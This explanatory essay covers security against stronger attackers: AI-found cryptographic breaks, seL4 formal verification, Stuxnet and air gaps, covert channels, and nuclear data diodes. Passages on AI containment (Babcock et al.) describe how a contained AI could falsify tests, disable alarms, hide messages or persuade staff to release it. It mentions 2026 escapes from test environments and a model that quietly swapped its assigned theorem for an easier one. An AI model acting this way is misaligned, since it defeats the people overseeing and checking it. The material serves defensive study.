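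Programmers also make mistakes. Before its work on HAWK and AES, Mythos had found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use to encrypt data. The best-known flaw of this type is Heartbleed, which people found in 2014. A missing length check in the OpenSSL library let strangers read parts of a server's memory, which sometimes contained its private key.

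Errors like these matter more to most users today than the attacks on HAWK and shortened AES, because they affect software that is already running. They are also easier to repair, since a corrected library can keep the same algorithm. A proof that the code is correct can rule out many of them in advance.

### Five possible worlds

Nobody knows for certain how much secrecy is possible, because the hardness assumptions are unproven. In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might be living in, depending on which problems are hard.

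| World | What would be true | What secrecy would survive |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | If an answer is quick to check, it is also quick to find | Only methods like the one-time pad |
| Heuristica | Some problems are hard, but hard examples are rare and difficult to come up with | Only methods like the one-time pad |
| Pessiland | Hard examples are common, but nobody can produce one along with its solution | Only methods like the one-time pad |
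| Minicrypt | People can produce hard problems with known solutions, but strangers cannot agree on a secret over a public line | Ciphers with a shared key |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret over a public line | Shared-key ciphers and public-key encryption |

Proving that P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica. Proving even a shared-key cipher secure would also require ruling out Heuristica and Pessiland, and then showing that the particular cipher is hard to break.

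Most experts believe that we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026). There are so many ways to scramble data that it would be surprising if a single trick undid them all. Public-key encryption needs a problem with much more structure, so that the intended recipient can reverse the scrambling, and mathematicians know only a few suitable problems. Schneier, quoted in the commentary, can imagine aliens good enough at mathematics to break all public-key encryption, but cannot imagine them breaking all shared-key ciphers.

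That argument rests on how messy the ciphers look, so it is weaker than a proof, but the 2026 results are consistent with it. The attack on HAWK used the kind of structure that public-key schemes depend on, and found enough of it to defeat the scheme. The attack on AES gained a factor of a few hundred on a version with three rounds removed.

### What decades of scrutiny are worth

HAWK was less than four years old when Mythos broke it. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, another post-quantum candidate, after it had reached the fourth round of an earlier NIST competition. Their attack took an hour on an ordinary computer and relied on a theorem from 1997, so here too part of the attack had been in the literature for years.

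RSA, the first widely used public-key scheme, has a better record. It dates from 1977, and ordinary computers still can't factor the large numbers it relies on. But in 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm for factoring them on a large quantum computer. Researchers hadn't foreseen this in seventeen years of work on factoring because they had been studying methods for ordinary computers.

Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to break RSA, but better methods alone have reduced the size required. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney estimated that it would take fewer than a million qubits and less than a week. Shor's method also breaks elliptic-curve schemes, which use shorter keys and should need a smaller machine. Shared-key ciphers are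 much less vulnerable, since the best general quantum attack on them, Grover's search, only halves the effective key length.

McEliece is the most interesting test of whether a scheme's age is evidence of its security. It dates from 1978 and is the oldest public-key encryption scheme that people still consider safe against quantum computers. In August 2026, Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues showed in *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* how to tell a McEliece public key from random data in time *n*^O(log *n*), where *n* is the length of the code the scheme uses. This grows far more slowly than an exponential. AI Frontiers says they acknowledged help from AI with their proof.

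An attacker who can tell a key from random data cannot necessarily decrypt messages. Vedenev (2026), in *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes*, proposed a way to recover the private key as well. Apon (2026), in *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack*, replied that experiments contradicted one of Vedenev's assumptions. Saarinen said in mid-August that he had seen no convincing evidence that the new approach breaks the standard version of McEliece, and no clear evidence that it doesn't. Whatever the outcome, researchers had missed something important about the scheme in nearly fifty years of study.

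A scheme's age is therefore a poor measure of how much scrutiny it has had. AI Frontiers estimates that only a few hundred people work on any one branch of post-quantum cryptography, while AES has probably had more attention than any other cipher. AI systems are likely to add the most scrutiny to the neglected schemes, because they can work through ideas that no specialist has had time to try.

Some claimed attacks, however, turn out to be wrong. In early August, Daniel Simon claimed to have found a fast quantum algorithm for a problem closely related to lattices. A working algorithm would have threatened the main post-quantum standards, but by the middle of the month three other researchers had proved that his could not work.

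### Living with unproven assumptions

Designers of shared-key ciphers can add rounds with little burden on users, because twice as many rounds take about twice as long to run. The margins vary widely. In the comparison by Fluri and colleagues, the attack on ChaCha, a cipher that many browsers use, covers 7 of 20 rounds. For PRESENT, a cipher for small devices, the attack reaches 29 of 31 rounds, though it is barely faster than trying all the keys. Extra margin is harder to add to public-key schemes, as HAWK's designers found.

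A safer alternative for signatures needs only a good hash function. To sign a single yes or no, Alice picks two random numbers in advance and publishes their fingerprints. She later reveals the first number for yes or the second for no, and anyone can check it against the published fingerprint. To forge the other answer, an attacker would have to find an input that produces its fingerprint. NIST has standardised schemes that extend this idea to long messages and many signatures, and they would still work in Minicrypt. But even the smallest signatures in NIST's main hash-based standard take up 7,856 bytes, about fourteen times as much as HAWK's.

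Another option is to combine two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. Many browsers already do this when they agree on a key, using an elliptic-curve scheme together with a lattice scheme. If somebody finds a fast attack on lattice schemes that runs on ordinary computers, the elliptic curve still protects the connection unless the attacker also has a large quantum computer. Combining two lattice schemes would add less protection, since one discovery might break both.

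Replacing a broken algorithm quickly would limit the damage, but AI Frontiers cites a NIST estimate that new algorithms take 10 to 20 years to come into general use. Quick replacement also protects signatures better than encryption. New forgeries are useless once everyone stops accepting the old signature scheme, but an eavesdropper who recorded encrypted messages before the replacement can still decrypt them when an attack appears.

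AI review before standardisation looks like good value. For about $100,000, Mythos found a flaw in HAWK that two years of expert review had missed, and it did so before anyone depended on the scheme. But capability lag limits this defence, because a review can only find what the reviewers' models can find. In the tests by Fluri and colleagues, the strongest model broke 42 of the 49 schemes with known attacks, while the one model anyone could download broke 32. An attacker with a better model than the reviewers might find a shortcut they missed, and would have good reason to keep it secret.

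Some users can avoid public-key encryption. AI Frontiers suggests preparing for Minicrypt by building services that hand out shared keys, perhaps on something like a SIM card, with several providers in different countries so that no single one can read the traffic. People who want to message strangers would have to trust such a service, but a water company wouldn't need one to communicate with its pumping stations. It already knows where they are, so a technician could install a different 256-bit key at each one during a routine visit.

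## seL4, an operating-system kernel proved correct

Formal verification is the method for ruling out coding errors like Heartbleed. Somebody writes down exactly what a program must do and proves, in steps a computer can check, that the program always does it. The best-known example is the seL4 kernel, which Australian researchers proved correct in 2009.

### A proof about one line of code

Suppose a controller reads two pressure sensors and needs the value halfway between the readings. If *a* is the lower reading and *b* the higher, a programmer would naturally write (*a* + *b*)/2. Each number occupies one byte, which holds values from 0 to 255. Readings of 20 and 40 correctly give 30. But readings of 100 and 200 add up to 300, which does not fit. The byte starts again from 0 after 255, so it holds 44, and the controller acts as if the pressure were 22 instead of 150.

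A specification for this function might require that whenever *a* is no greater than *b*, the answer lies between them. This cannot be proved for (*a* + *b*)/2, because the proof requires *a* + *b* to be at most 255 and nothing guarantees that. The programmer can write *a* + (*b* − *a*)/2 instead. The difference *b* − *a* always fits in a byte. Half of it, rounded down, is between 0 and *b* − *a*, so adding it to *a* gives an answer between *a* and *b*. This argument covers all 32,896 possible pairs of readings. It also works for 64-bit numbers, which have far too many pairs to test.

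However, a function that always returned *a* would also meet this specification. The proof doesn't cover what happens if another part of the program supplies the higher reading first. It also assumes that the processor adds correctly.

### What the seL4 researchers proved

A kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so one mistake in it can undo the security of everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, so its designers moved as much as they could, including device drivers, out of the kernel and into ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, report 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines.

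Klein and colleagues wrote a specification of what the kernel should do in response to each request. They proved that a more detailed design does only what the specification allows, and then that the C code does only what the design allows. Most of the effort went into proving that more than 150 conditions hold throughout, such as that every reference the kernel might use leads to an object of the right type.

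The proof ran to 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, about a tenth of the work of proving it correct. Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the proof exposed another 144.

At that point the researchers still had to trust the compiler, which turns C into instructions for the processor. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes further proofs that removed this need and established two security properties.

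| What they proved | Meaning | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The C code does only what the specification allows | 20.5, including 9 on general tools |
| Binary correctness | The processor's instructions do what the C code says | 2 |
| Integrity | No program can change data without permission | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality | No program can learn another's data without permission | 3.4 |

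The security proofs took relatively little work because the researchers could reason about the specification, which is simpler than the code, and rely on the earlier proof to extend most of the result to the C code. By 2014 the proofs and specifications came to 480,000 lines. The kernel and its correctness proof had cost $362 per line of code, while the industry's rule of thumb was about $1,000 per line for a less demanding security certification.

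These theorems apply to every attacker because the researchers' model allows a program running on the kernel to change its own memory in any way and make any request. The results therefore hold even for malicious programs that no human could have written. An attacker can cause a buffer overflow by sending a program more data than it has set aside space for, so that the excess overwrites something else. In an ordinary kernel, a better AI might find an overflow that the defenders' AI missed, but seL4 has none if the proof's assumptions hold. Unlike the security of encryption, this guarantee does not depend on an unproven hardness assumption.

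### A helicopter under attack

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried the approach on a quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself, in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a red team of professional hackers attacked the helicopter's original software in 2013 and gained enough control to crash it or send it wherever they liked. Hackers also took over the quadcopter when it ran conventional software. They got in through its camera, replaced the encryption keys that protected its radio commands, and flew it back to their own base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

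Boeing's engineers did most of the work of securing the helicopter, although they were not specialists in verification. They concentrated on the mission computer, which communicates with the ground and passes commands to the flight computer. They first put its existing software in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4, then split it into compartments. They rebuilt the communication and encryption parts in a language that prevents memory errors. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux, in a compartment they assumed an attacker could take over. Data from that compartment could reach the rest of the system only through a component that checked it.

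The red team then got all the code and documentation, access to all external communications, and full administrator control of the camera's compartment, but could not break out of it. According to a magazine article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the hackers had six weeks with the aircraft in one round of testing. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission near Mesa, Arizona, while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight, and the safety pilot never touched the controls. DARPA says two test pilots were on board.

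Giving the red team control of the camera's compartment made this a better test than an ordinary break-in attempt, because it simulated an attacker who could defeat Linux at will, whatever the hackers' own skill. Their failure to get any further does depend on their skill, so it is weak evidence about what a superhuman attacker could do. The proof is better evidence of that, and the hackers were mainly useful for looking for assumptions that the engineers had overlooked.

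### Where the proof stops

Klein and colleagues wrote in 2009 that a cynic might say their proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They replied that the specification is shorter and easier to reason about, and that the proof rules out whole classes of bugs. The later proofs of integrity and confidentiality also help, because they check the specification against simpler statements of what users want.

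A specification can still omit something important. Buterin (2026), in *A shallow dive into formal verification*, recalls an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin devised in 1979. Rabin proved that anyone who could decrypt its messages could also factor a large number, which was supposed to be too hard. Ronald Rivest then noticed that the rightful recipient can decrypt messages. An attacker who tricks her into decrypting a specially chosen message can use the steps of Rabin's proof to factor the number and read everything else she receives. The theorem was true, but it did not cover an attacker who could get the victim to decrypt messages.

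Another problem is that real processors do things the model leaves out. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Suppose a spy program fills the cache with its own data, then waits while another program does one of two things, depending on a secret bit. Each action pushes a different part of the spy's data out of the cache. When the spy reads its data again, it can work out the bit from which part arrives late. The spy has read only its own memory, so it has broken no rule in the specification. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the confidentiality proof does not cover timing leaks like this.

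The Spectre attacks, which became public in 2018, made such leaks much more serious. Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early, and they discard the results if the guess was wrong. An attacker can cause a wrong guess that makes the processor briefly run instructions that use a secret, and traces remain in the cache after the processor discards the results. Heiser (2018), one of seL4's designers, reported that each of the five processors he examined had a timing leak that software could not close. On one Intel chip, countermeasures reduced the leak through the data cache a hundredfold but had no effect on the leak through the processor's record of recent branches.

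Rowhammer, which researchers described in 2014, threatens integrity as well. Repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip can disturb the electric charge in the next row and flip bits there, so a program may be able to change data it has no permission to change. The proof assumes that memory keeps whatever the processor last wrote to it.

The seL4 researchers are now trying to prove that the kernel can prevent timing leaks by stopping programs from leaving traces in hardware that other programs can measure. Sison (2026) says this work relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software. If chipmakers honour such a contract, the proof will cover the known leaks. But processors had been executing instructions speculatively for some twenty years before anyone published Spectre, an attack that exploits this, and a more intelligent attacker might discover other physical effects that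 no model includes. Here the defence depends on intelligence again, although the attacker has to discover something new about hardware rather than find one more bug among thousands.

Most of a real system is also outside the proof. On the Little Bird, seL4 kept the compartments apart, but it could not stop a faulty encryption component from accepting a forged command. The argument that the whole system kept the helicopter safe was partly informal. The confidentiality proof had restrictions too. Slides from NICTA (2013), the institute where the researchers worked, list one that forbids devices such as network cards from writing directly to memory, which they normally do for speed.

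Partial verification can also mislead people about what is safe. Buterin mentions libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library. In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda reported that, given the same input, one version produced different keys and signatures on different machines. The error was in a section that nobody had finished verifying.

### Proofs as a way to control AI

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to extend formal verification to nearly everything a dangerous AI could use. Each program would carry a proof that it meets a specification, and hardware would not run a program without one. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make its DNA and spread it with drones. Under the proposal, the design software, the DNA synthesisers and the drones would not operate without a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro would start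 with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the chips that run advanced AI.

Their main argument is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. It might take a superhuman AI to write a complicated program and prove it safe, but a small, simple checker can verify each step. People could get the program and the proof from an AI they don't trust, and reject anything that fails the check. However intelligent the AI is, it cannot prove a falsehood. Capability lag would then matter as little to the people checking proofs as it does to someone with a long enough cryptographic key.

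The hard part is deciding what to prove. "Safe for humans" is much harder to define than "between *a* and *b*". Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a mathematical model that predicts what the sequence does in a human body, and the proof would be only as reliable as the model. Tegmark and Omohundro would keep people in charge of specifications, with help from AI, and they suggest starting with easier goals, such as proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They think this goal is quite easy to specify, but such a proof would not rule out a break-in with a stolen password.

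Buterin supports formal verification but denies that it can prove software secure in the ordinary sense. Such a proof would have to compare the program with what people want and expect, which nobody can write down in full. This seems to refute Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that their approach would guarantee control of a superintelligent AI. The objection doesn't apply to the more modest idea of requiring proofs of simple properties for the most important machines, which would leave any attacker with fewer openings.

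An untrusted AI would also have a reason to look for bugs in the checker, since a bug could let it get a false proof accepted. Klein and colleagues had a partial answer in 2009. Their proof software can export a proof for a separate, much smaller checker to verify.

### When machines write the proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to greatly reduce the work needed to produce proofs, and by 2026 this had begun. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, a developer describes approving AI-written theorems and proofs on a phone, at a rate of 200 to 600 changes a day. This rate is hard to compare with the 20 person-years spent on seL4, because a change may be trivial.

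The evm-asm project aims to produce a fully verified version of the program that runs Ethereum's contracts. Its developers write a fast version directly in a processor's basic instructions and want to prove that it behaves the same as a slower version that people can read. Developers at Category Labs, which works on software for the Monad blockchain, found that AI models often missed bugs when reviewing C++ code but caught them when trying to prove the same code correct, according to Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026).

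Buterin lets AI models work on programs and proofs for hours without supervision, because the proof checker rejects any step that does not follow. He then reads only the final statement of what the model has proved. He needs to read it because a model can replace the statement he asked it to prove with an easier one, as one did.

He thinks software will increasingly divide into a small, secure core and a less reliable outer part that runs with as few permissions as possible, much as the Little Bird's software already did. AI would write plenty of careless code for the outer part, while developers would use cheap proofs to make the core far more reliable than it is now. He is arguing against the view that defenders can stay safe only by spending more on AI than attackers do.

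A correctness proof is most convincing when the requirement is much simpler than the program. Ethereum's developers are verifying a complicated system that checks whether somebody has run a program correctly, but its main requirement is only that if the check succeeds, the program did produce the stated output. Many industrial controllers also have simple requirements, such as never running a pump when the tank is empty. But nobody has a comparable definition of what a spam filter should let through.

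As proofs become easier to produce, many more kernels, cryptographic libraries and controllers will therefore probably have defences that do not depend on out-thinking the attacker, but few complete systems will. Hirai (2026) says in *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs* that verification is "cheaper than ever", and that the question is how anyone knows that what a machine has proved corresponds to reality. Suppose an engineer proves that a controller opens a relief valve whenever the pressure reading goes above 150. An attacker who makes the sensor report 100 can keep the valve shut while the pressure rises, and the proof will still be correct.

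## Stuxnet and the air gap at Natanz

Stuxnet, the best-known attack that used false pressure readings, targeted controllers that ran equipment at Natanz, an underground uranium enrichment plant in Iran. The controllers had no connection to the internet. A Belarusian anti-virus company discovered the malware in June 2010. Most experts think the United States and Israel built it, although neither government has admitted this.

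Researchers have analysed Stuxnet's code in great detail, so there is little doubt about what it was designed to do. How it crossed the air gap and how much damage it did are much less certain.

### What it did to the centrifuges

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Iran's centrifuges were an old and unreliable design, but Iran could make them faster than they broke. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes a protection system that kept the plant running despite constant failures. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from its neighbours, and other valves released any excess pressure this caused.

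The first version of Stuxnet attacked this protection system. It closed valves so that gas kept flowing in but could not get out, and kept the release valves shut. It also recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack. The plant's control program received these readings, so the alarms stayed silent and the screens in the control room looked normal. The code monitored the centrifuges closely while the pressure rose. Langner infers that the attackers wanted the rotors to wear out early, because losing hundreds at once would have led Iranian engineers to the cause.

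In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler method. About once a month, the new version of Stuxnet either ran the centrifuges a third too fast for fifteen minutes or slowed them almost to a standstill and then sped them up again. A rotor shakes as it passes through certain speeds and may break each time.

Many accounts, including Gupta's recent *How Stuxnet changed cyber warfare, and why it still matters*, say that operators saw replayed data during these attacks too. Langner says this is a misconception. The second attack only suspended the normal control program, so the controller's memory kept the last speeds recorded before the attack, and any screen that relied on that memory would have shown them. He could not tell from photographs of the control rooms whether the operators had such a screen. He adds that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard 164 machines slow down together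 if they had taken off their ear protection.

The damage is hard to measure. International inspectors reported a sharp rise in broken centrifuges from 2009, and Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that a software attack had affected some. But the centrifuges often broke anyway, and Langner notes that the problems of 2009 could have had another cause. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* concludes that Stuxnet failed if it was meant to destroy every centrifuge in the plant. If the attackers wanted to break a limited number without being noticed, it may have worked for a while.

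### Who carried it in

The best evidence about the route concerns the later versions, because each copy kept a history of the computers it had infected. The 2011 *Stuxnet Dossier* by the security company Symantec used 3,280 copies to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten original ones. The original infections took place between June 2009 and May 2010 at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. In one case, the first infection came only twelve hours after the attackers compiled the code. Gupta says the five were suppliers whose staff often travelled to and from Natanz.

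This shows where the attackers started, but not how the malware got from there into the plant. Symantec suggests, but labels as speculation, that a contractor or an insider carried it in, perhaps on a removable drive and perhaps unknowingly.

McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the first version was in circulation by November 2007 and spread only through infected project files for the Siemens software that engineers use to program controllers. All other accounts of its delivery come from journalists and their anonymous sources, and those accounts have changed.

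In *Revealed*, Zetter and Modderkolk (2019) reported that Dutch intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic for a front company. He reportedly supplied information about the plant and later delivered the malware. According to SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel*, he either installed it himself from a USB stick or infected the system of an engineer who worked there.

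In 2024 the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant reported that the person who brought the malware into Natanz was Erik van Sabben, a Dutchman who worked for a transport company in Dubai, rather than the Iranian identified in earlier accounts. The newspaper had spent two years on the story and interviewed dozens of people, including 19 from the Dutch security services, according to DutchNews' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). One source said the malware was on a water pump that van Sabben installed. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian Nuclear Facility* says it is unclear whether he knew what he was doing. He died in a motorcycle accident, two weeks after the attack according to SecurityWeek and two years after it according to DutchNews.

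Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, told the newspaper that he could not confirm the story about the pump because the matter was still classified. Langner responded that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". His objection fits the first version, which infected a computer only when somebody opened one of the project files. A pump might have come with such a file, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

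The accounts disagree about the person and the object, but all involve somebody with an apparently legitimate reason to be in the plant.

### A slow link carried by people

A working plant needs software updates, new settings and repairs. Engineers program its controllers from ordinary Windows laptops, which they sometimes have to connect by cable to one machine at a time. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Langner as saying that contractors who bring such equipment on site are a much easier target than the plant itself.

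An air gap is therefore usually a slow link in which a person carries the data. It is slow because a question sent in on one visit may not get an answer until the next, but it can still carry a lot of data. A technician who brings in a full 64-gigabyte memory stick once a month delivers an average of about 200,000 bits per second, more than three times the speed of a dial-up modem.

Langner thinks that people who responded to Stuxnet by recommending air gaps had not understood the attack. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the gap as the whole defence, but the gap at Natanz did make the attack harder. The attackers had to infect suppliers or recruit people. Symantec thinks they could not expect to control Stuxnet over the internet once it reached its target computers, so they built everything it needed into the malware and made it spread by itself. By September 2010 it had infected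 about 100,000 computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. The later versions were also much more conspicuous than the first, which had gone unnoticed for years.

Other attackers have crossed air gaps in much the same way. The security company ESET compared 17 sets of malware built for isolated networks over 15 years. SecurityWeek reported that all 17 used USB drives to cross the gap and attacked Windows computers, and that four of them appeared in 2020 alone. ESET's study, *Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022), included only malware that provided a hidden, offline way for an isolated system and the attacker to communicate.

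They divide the 17 into connected and offline types. In a connected attack, the attacker infects an ordinary office computer over the internet. That computer puts malware on any USB drive plugged into it. When the drive is used in an isolated machine and then returns to the office computer, it brings back stolen files. An offline attack has no such computer to relay messages, so somebody on site has to handle the drive.

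A plant that refused all USB drives would have blocked every crossing in the survey, though it would still need another way to bring in updates. But the survey covers only malware that somebody found. The groups behind that malware were skilled and often worked for governments, and more careful groups may have used methods that nobody has noticed. ESET says that an air gap "is not a silver bullet", because attackers can still exploit outdated systems and poor habits.

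### Leaks by sound, light, heat and radio

Researchers have also shown that an isolated computer can send data without a drive or a cable. Malware on the computer can vary something that a nearby device can detect, such as the noise of the fan. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have published many of these experiments. Michael Hanspach and Michael Goetz sent data by ultrasound, using the speakers and microphones of ordinary laptops.

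| Signal | Highest reported rate | Reported distance | Time for 1 KB | Time for 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from a neighbouring computer | 8 bits per hour | 40 centimetres | 6 weeks | 114,000 years |
| Fan noise | 900 bits per hour | 8 metres | 9 hours | 1,000 years |
| Ultrasound | 20 bits per second | 20 metres | 7 minutes | 13 years |
| Radio emission from a display cable | 480 bits per second | 7 metres | 17 seconds | 6 months |
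| Flashes of a disk-drive light | 4,000 bits per second | Line of sight | 2 seconds | 3 weeks |

The ultrasound rate is in the middle of this range. At that rate, a thief would need nearly 13 years to steal a 1 GB file but less than seven minutes to steal a 1 KB file of keys.

These methods generally require the attacker to have malware running on the isolated computer to produce the signal, and to control a phone, camera or second computer close enough to receive it. So they can help get data out of an isolated system, but they do not explain how malware got in. As of 2021, no publicly disclosed attack had used one, according to ESET's news site, WeLiveSecurity (2021). This is unsurprising, because an attacker who can already get a USB drive in and out has little need for anything so slow.

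A more capable attacker could probably find new signals of this kind and make better use of the known ones. Shannon's limit on the data rate would still hold, but defenders cannot calculate it for a signal they have not thought of. Distance and shielding help against many signals at once, because both weaken what reaches the receiver.

### What a gap can keep from a better attacker

Whether an air gap still works against a more capable attacker depends on what the defender uses it for. If it is meant to keep secrets in, it is least reliable for small ones such as keys, because a single leak is enough and the defender can't undo it. Large collections of data are better protected, unless somebody carries out a drive.

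An air gap is better at keeping commands out, since none can arrive over the internet. But an attacker can write them in advance and have somebody carry them in, as happened with Stuxnet. A better programmer would write commands more likely to work on arrival.

Some attacks may not need to reach the plant. In 2026 the security researchers Vitaly Kamluk and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade described fast16, sabotage malware that probably dates from 2005. The Slovenian news article *Tajno orožje za napad na Iran, o katerem niso smeli govoriti* (2026) reports that fast16 alters the results of scientific and engineering calculations and that its target may have been Iran's nuclear programme. There is no evidence that anyone used it for sabotage. If somebody corrupted the calculations behind a new part, engineers could carry the mistake across an air gap in their drawings.

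The protection most likely to survive is that the attacker cannot watch what happens and react. Over a network, an intruder can try something, see the result and correct it within seconds. If the only link is a technician's monthly visit, the intruder gets about twelve corrections a year. A more intelligent attacker needs fewer corrections, but still can't know facts about the plant that it has no way to observe. Langner points out that Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group, which would have made the first version of Stuxnet useless, a risk the attackers had to accept when they sent it.

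This protection has limits too. If a plant sends its readings out through a data diode, an attacker may be able to monitor them. Malware might also include an AI model that could analyse the plant and adapt the attack without outside contact. A small model would fit on a USB stick, but it would have to run on the plant's own computers, which are often old and slow. The protection therefore depends partly on how well small models come to work on such hardware.

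### When the attacker starts inside

Some researchers want to use air gaps to contain a dangerous AI system while they test it. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) argue that disconnecting such a system from the internet does nothing to protect the tests, the systems that monitor the AI, or the hardware it runs on. These are all on the same side of the gap as the AI, which could falsify a result, disable an alarm, or leave a copy of itself in the hardware that survives wiping the disks.

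They therefore recommend combining physical isolation with several kinds of software barrier inside the laboratory. They don't think any of the software barriers would be enough alone. Every major product for confining programs that they examined had had critical flaws discovered in the previous two years, and they saw no reason to think such products would ever withstand an intelligence greater than ours.

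People often describe both software settings and physical gaps as isolation, but they fail in different ways. A bug or a careless click can put a laptop back online if its Wi-Fi is switched off in the settings, but no software can if the Wi-Fi hardware has been removed. In the 2026 incidents in which AI systems got out of laboratories' test environments, the isolation that failed was a software setting.

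Even a complete physical gap leaves a link through the researchers, who have to read the AI's answers. Babcock and colleagues worry that the AI could hide messages in its output or persuade someone to let it out. One of their strictest proposals would limit it to a few yes-or-no answers, shuffled before anyone sees them. Ten such answers can carry at most ten bits, which is hardly enough for a persuasive argument. Babcock and colleagues expect competing researchers to reject restrictions this severe, because anyone who accepted them would fall behind.

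## One-way links and mechanical protections in nuclear plants

A nuclear plant can't cut off its computers as completely as Babcock and colleagues would cut off a dangerous AI, because people elsewhere need its readings. Maintenance engineers watch for pumps that are starting to vibrate, and emergency planners need to know the reactor's state. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, therefore wants a plant's most important computers to send data over a network but not receive any. Plants also have safety devices that contain no software, so an intruder who takes over every computer still can't reprogram them.

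### The worm at Davis-Besse

On 25 January 2003 a worm called Slammer, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next, infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes. It also got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The plant's firewall would have blocked it, but a contractor's direct line into the plant's business network bypassed the firewall. The worm then crossed into the plant's own network and copied itself so fast that other traffic could not get through. Operators lost a display of important safety readings for nearly five hours and the plant's main monitoring computer for about six.

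The reactor had been shut down for repairs since the previous year, and the safety display had an analogue backup that the Slammer worm could not affect. The incident shows that a firewall protects only the routes that pass through it, but it gives little evidence of how a plant would withstand a clever attacker, because nobody had aimed Slammer at a power plant.

Slammer fitted into a single packet of 376 bytes and needed no reply from the computer it infected, so it could have entered the plant through a one-way link that carried data in. A link that only carried data out would have stopped it, provided there was no other route.

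### What the NRC requires

After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered plants to deal with certain computer weaknesses, and in March 2009 it issued a general rule, 10 CFR 73.54. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, under the title *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*. Operators must protect the computers involved in safety, security and emergency response, along with any supporting equipment that could interfere with them. The protection must work against the "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers a plant must be able to withstand.

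Air gaps and data diodes appear in Regulatory Guide 5.71, which describes one way of complying with the rule that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff will accept. The rule itself doesn't mention them. The commission's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), a draft of the guide's first revision, divides a plant's computers into five levels. Level 4 is the most protected and contains the safety and security systems. Data may flow from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2, but not back. For example, a pump's controller at level 4 can send the pump's temperature to a maintenance database at level 3, but the database cannot send the controller a command or even a request to repeat a reading.

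An operator could enforce a one-way link with software, but the NRC prefers hardware that can physically carry data in only one direction. Operators can also disconnect a device from all other digital equipment and use an analogue signal instead. A common type represents a reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so 12 milliamps means halfway up the scale. An instrument that only measures the current cannot receive a program through it, although whoever controls the other end can still send a false reading.

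The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that a diode alone is not enough, because malware can also arrive through suppliers, wireless connections, portable drives or someone with physical access. Software updates still have to get in, so the operator should check that each one contains no known malware and that nobody has altered it on the way. A digital signature can show mathematically whether an update has been altered. Scanning for known malware has the same weakness as a spam filter, because an attacker can design something it doesn't recognise.

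Compliance was slow. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, inspections to confirm that plants had fully carried out their programmes began only in 2017. The industry's trade association had asked for a narrower rule in 2014, a request the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2021) eventually refused.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is now more willing to relax its requirements. *Modernizing Security Requirements*, a proposal it published in June 2026, would cut about 19% of the security measures in the guide and let applicants for new reactors choose a rule that matches protection to the consequences of an attack. It would also abolish a special procedure for reporting cyberattacks, which no operator has ever used. Operators have reported cyber incidents through the ordinary safety and security channels, so the procedure's disuse does not show that there have been no attacks.

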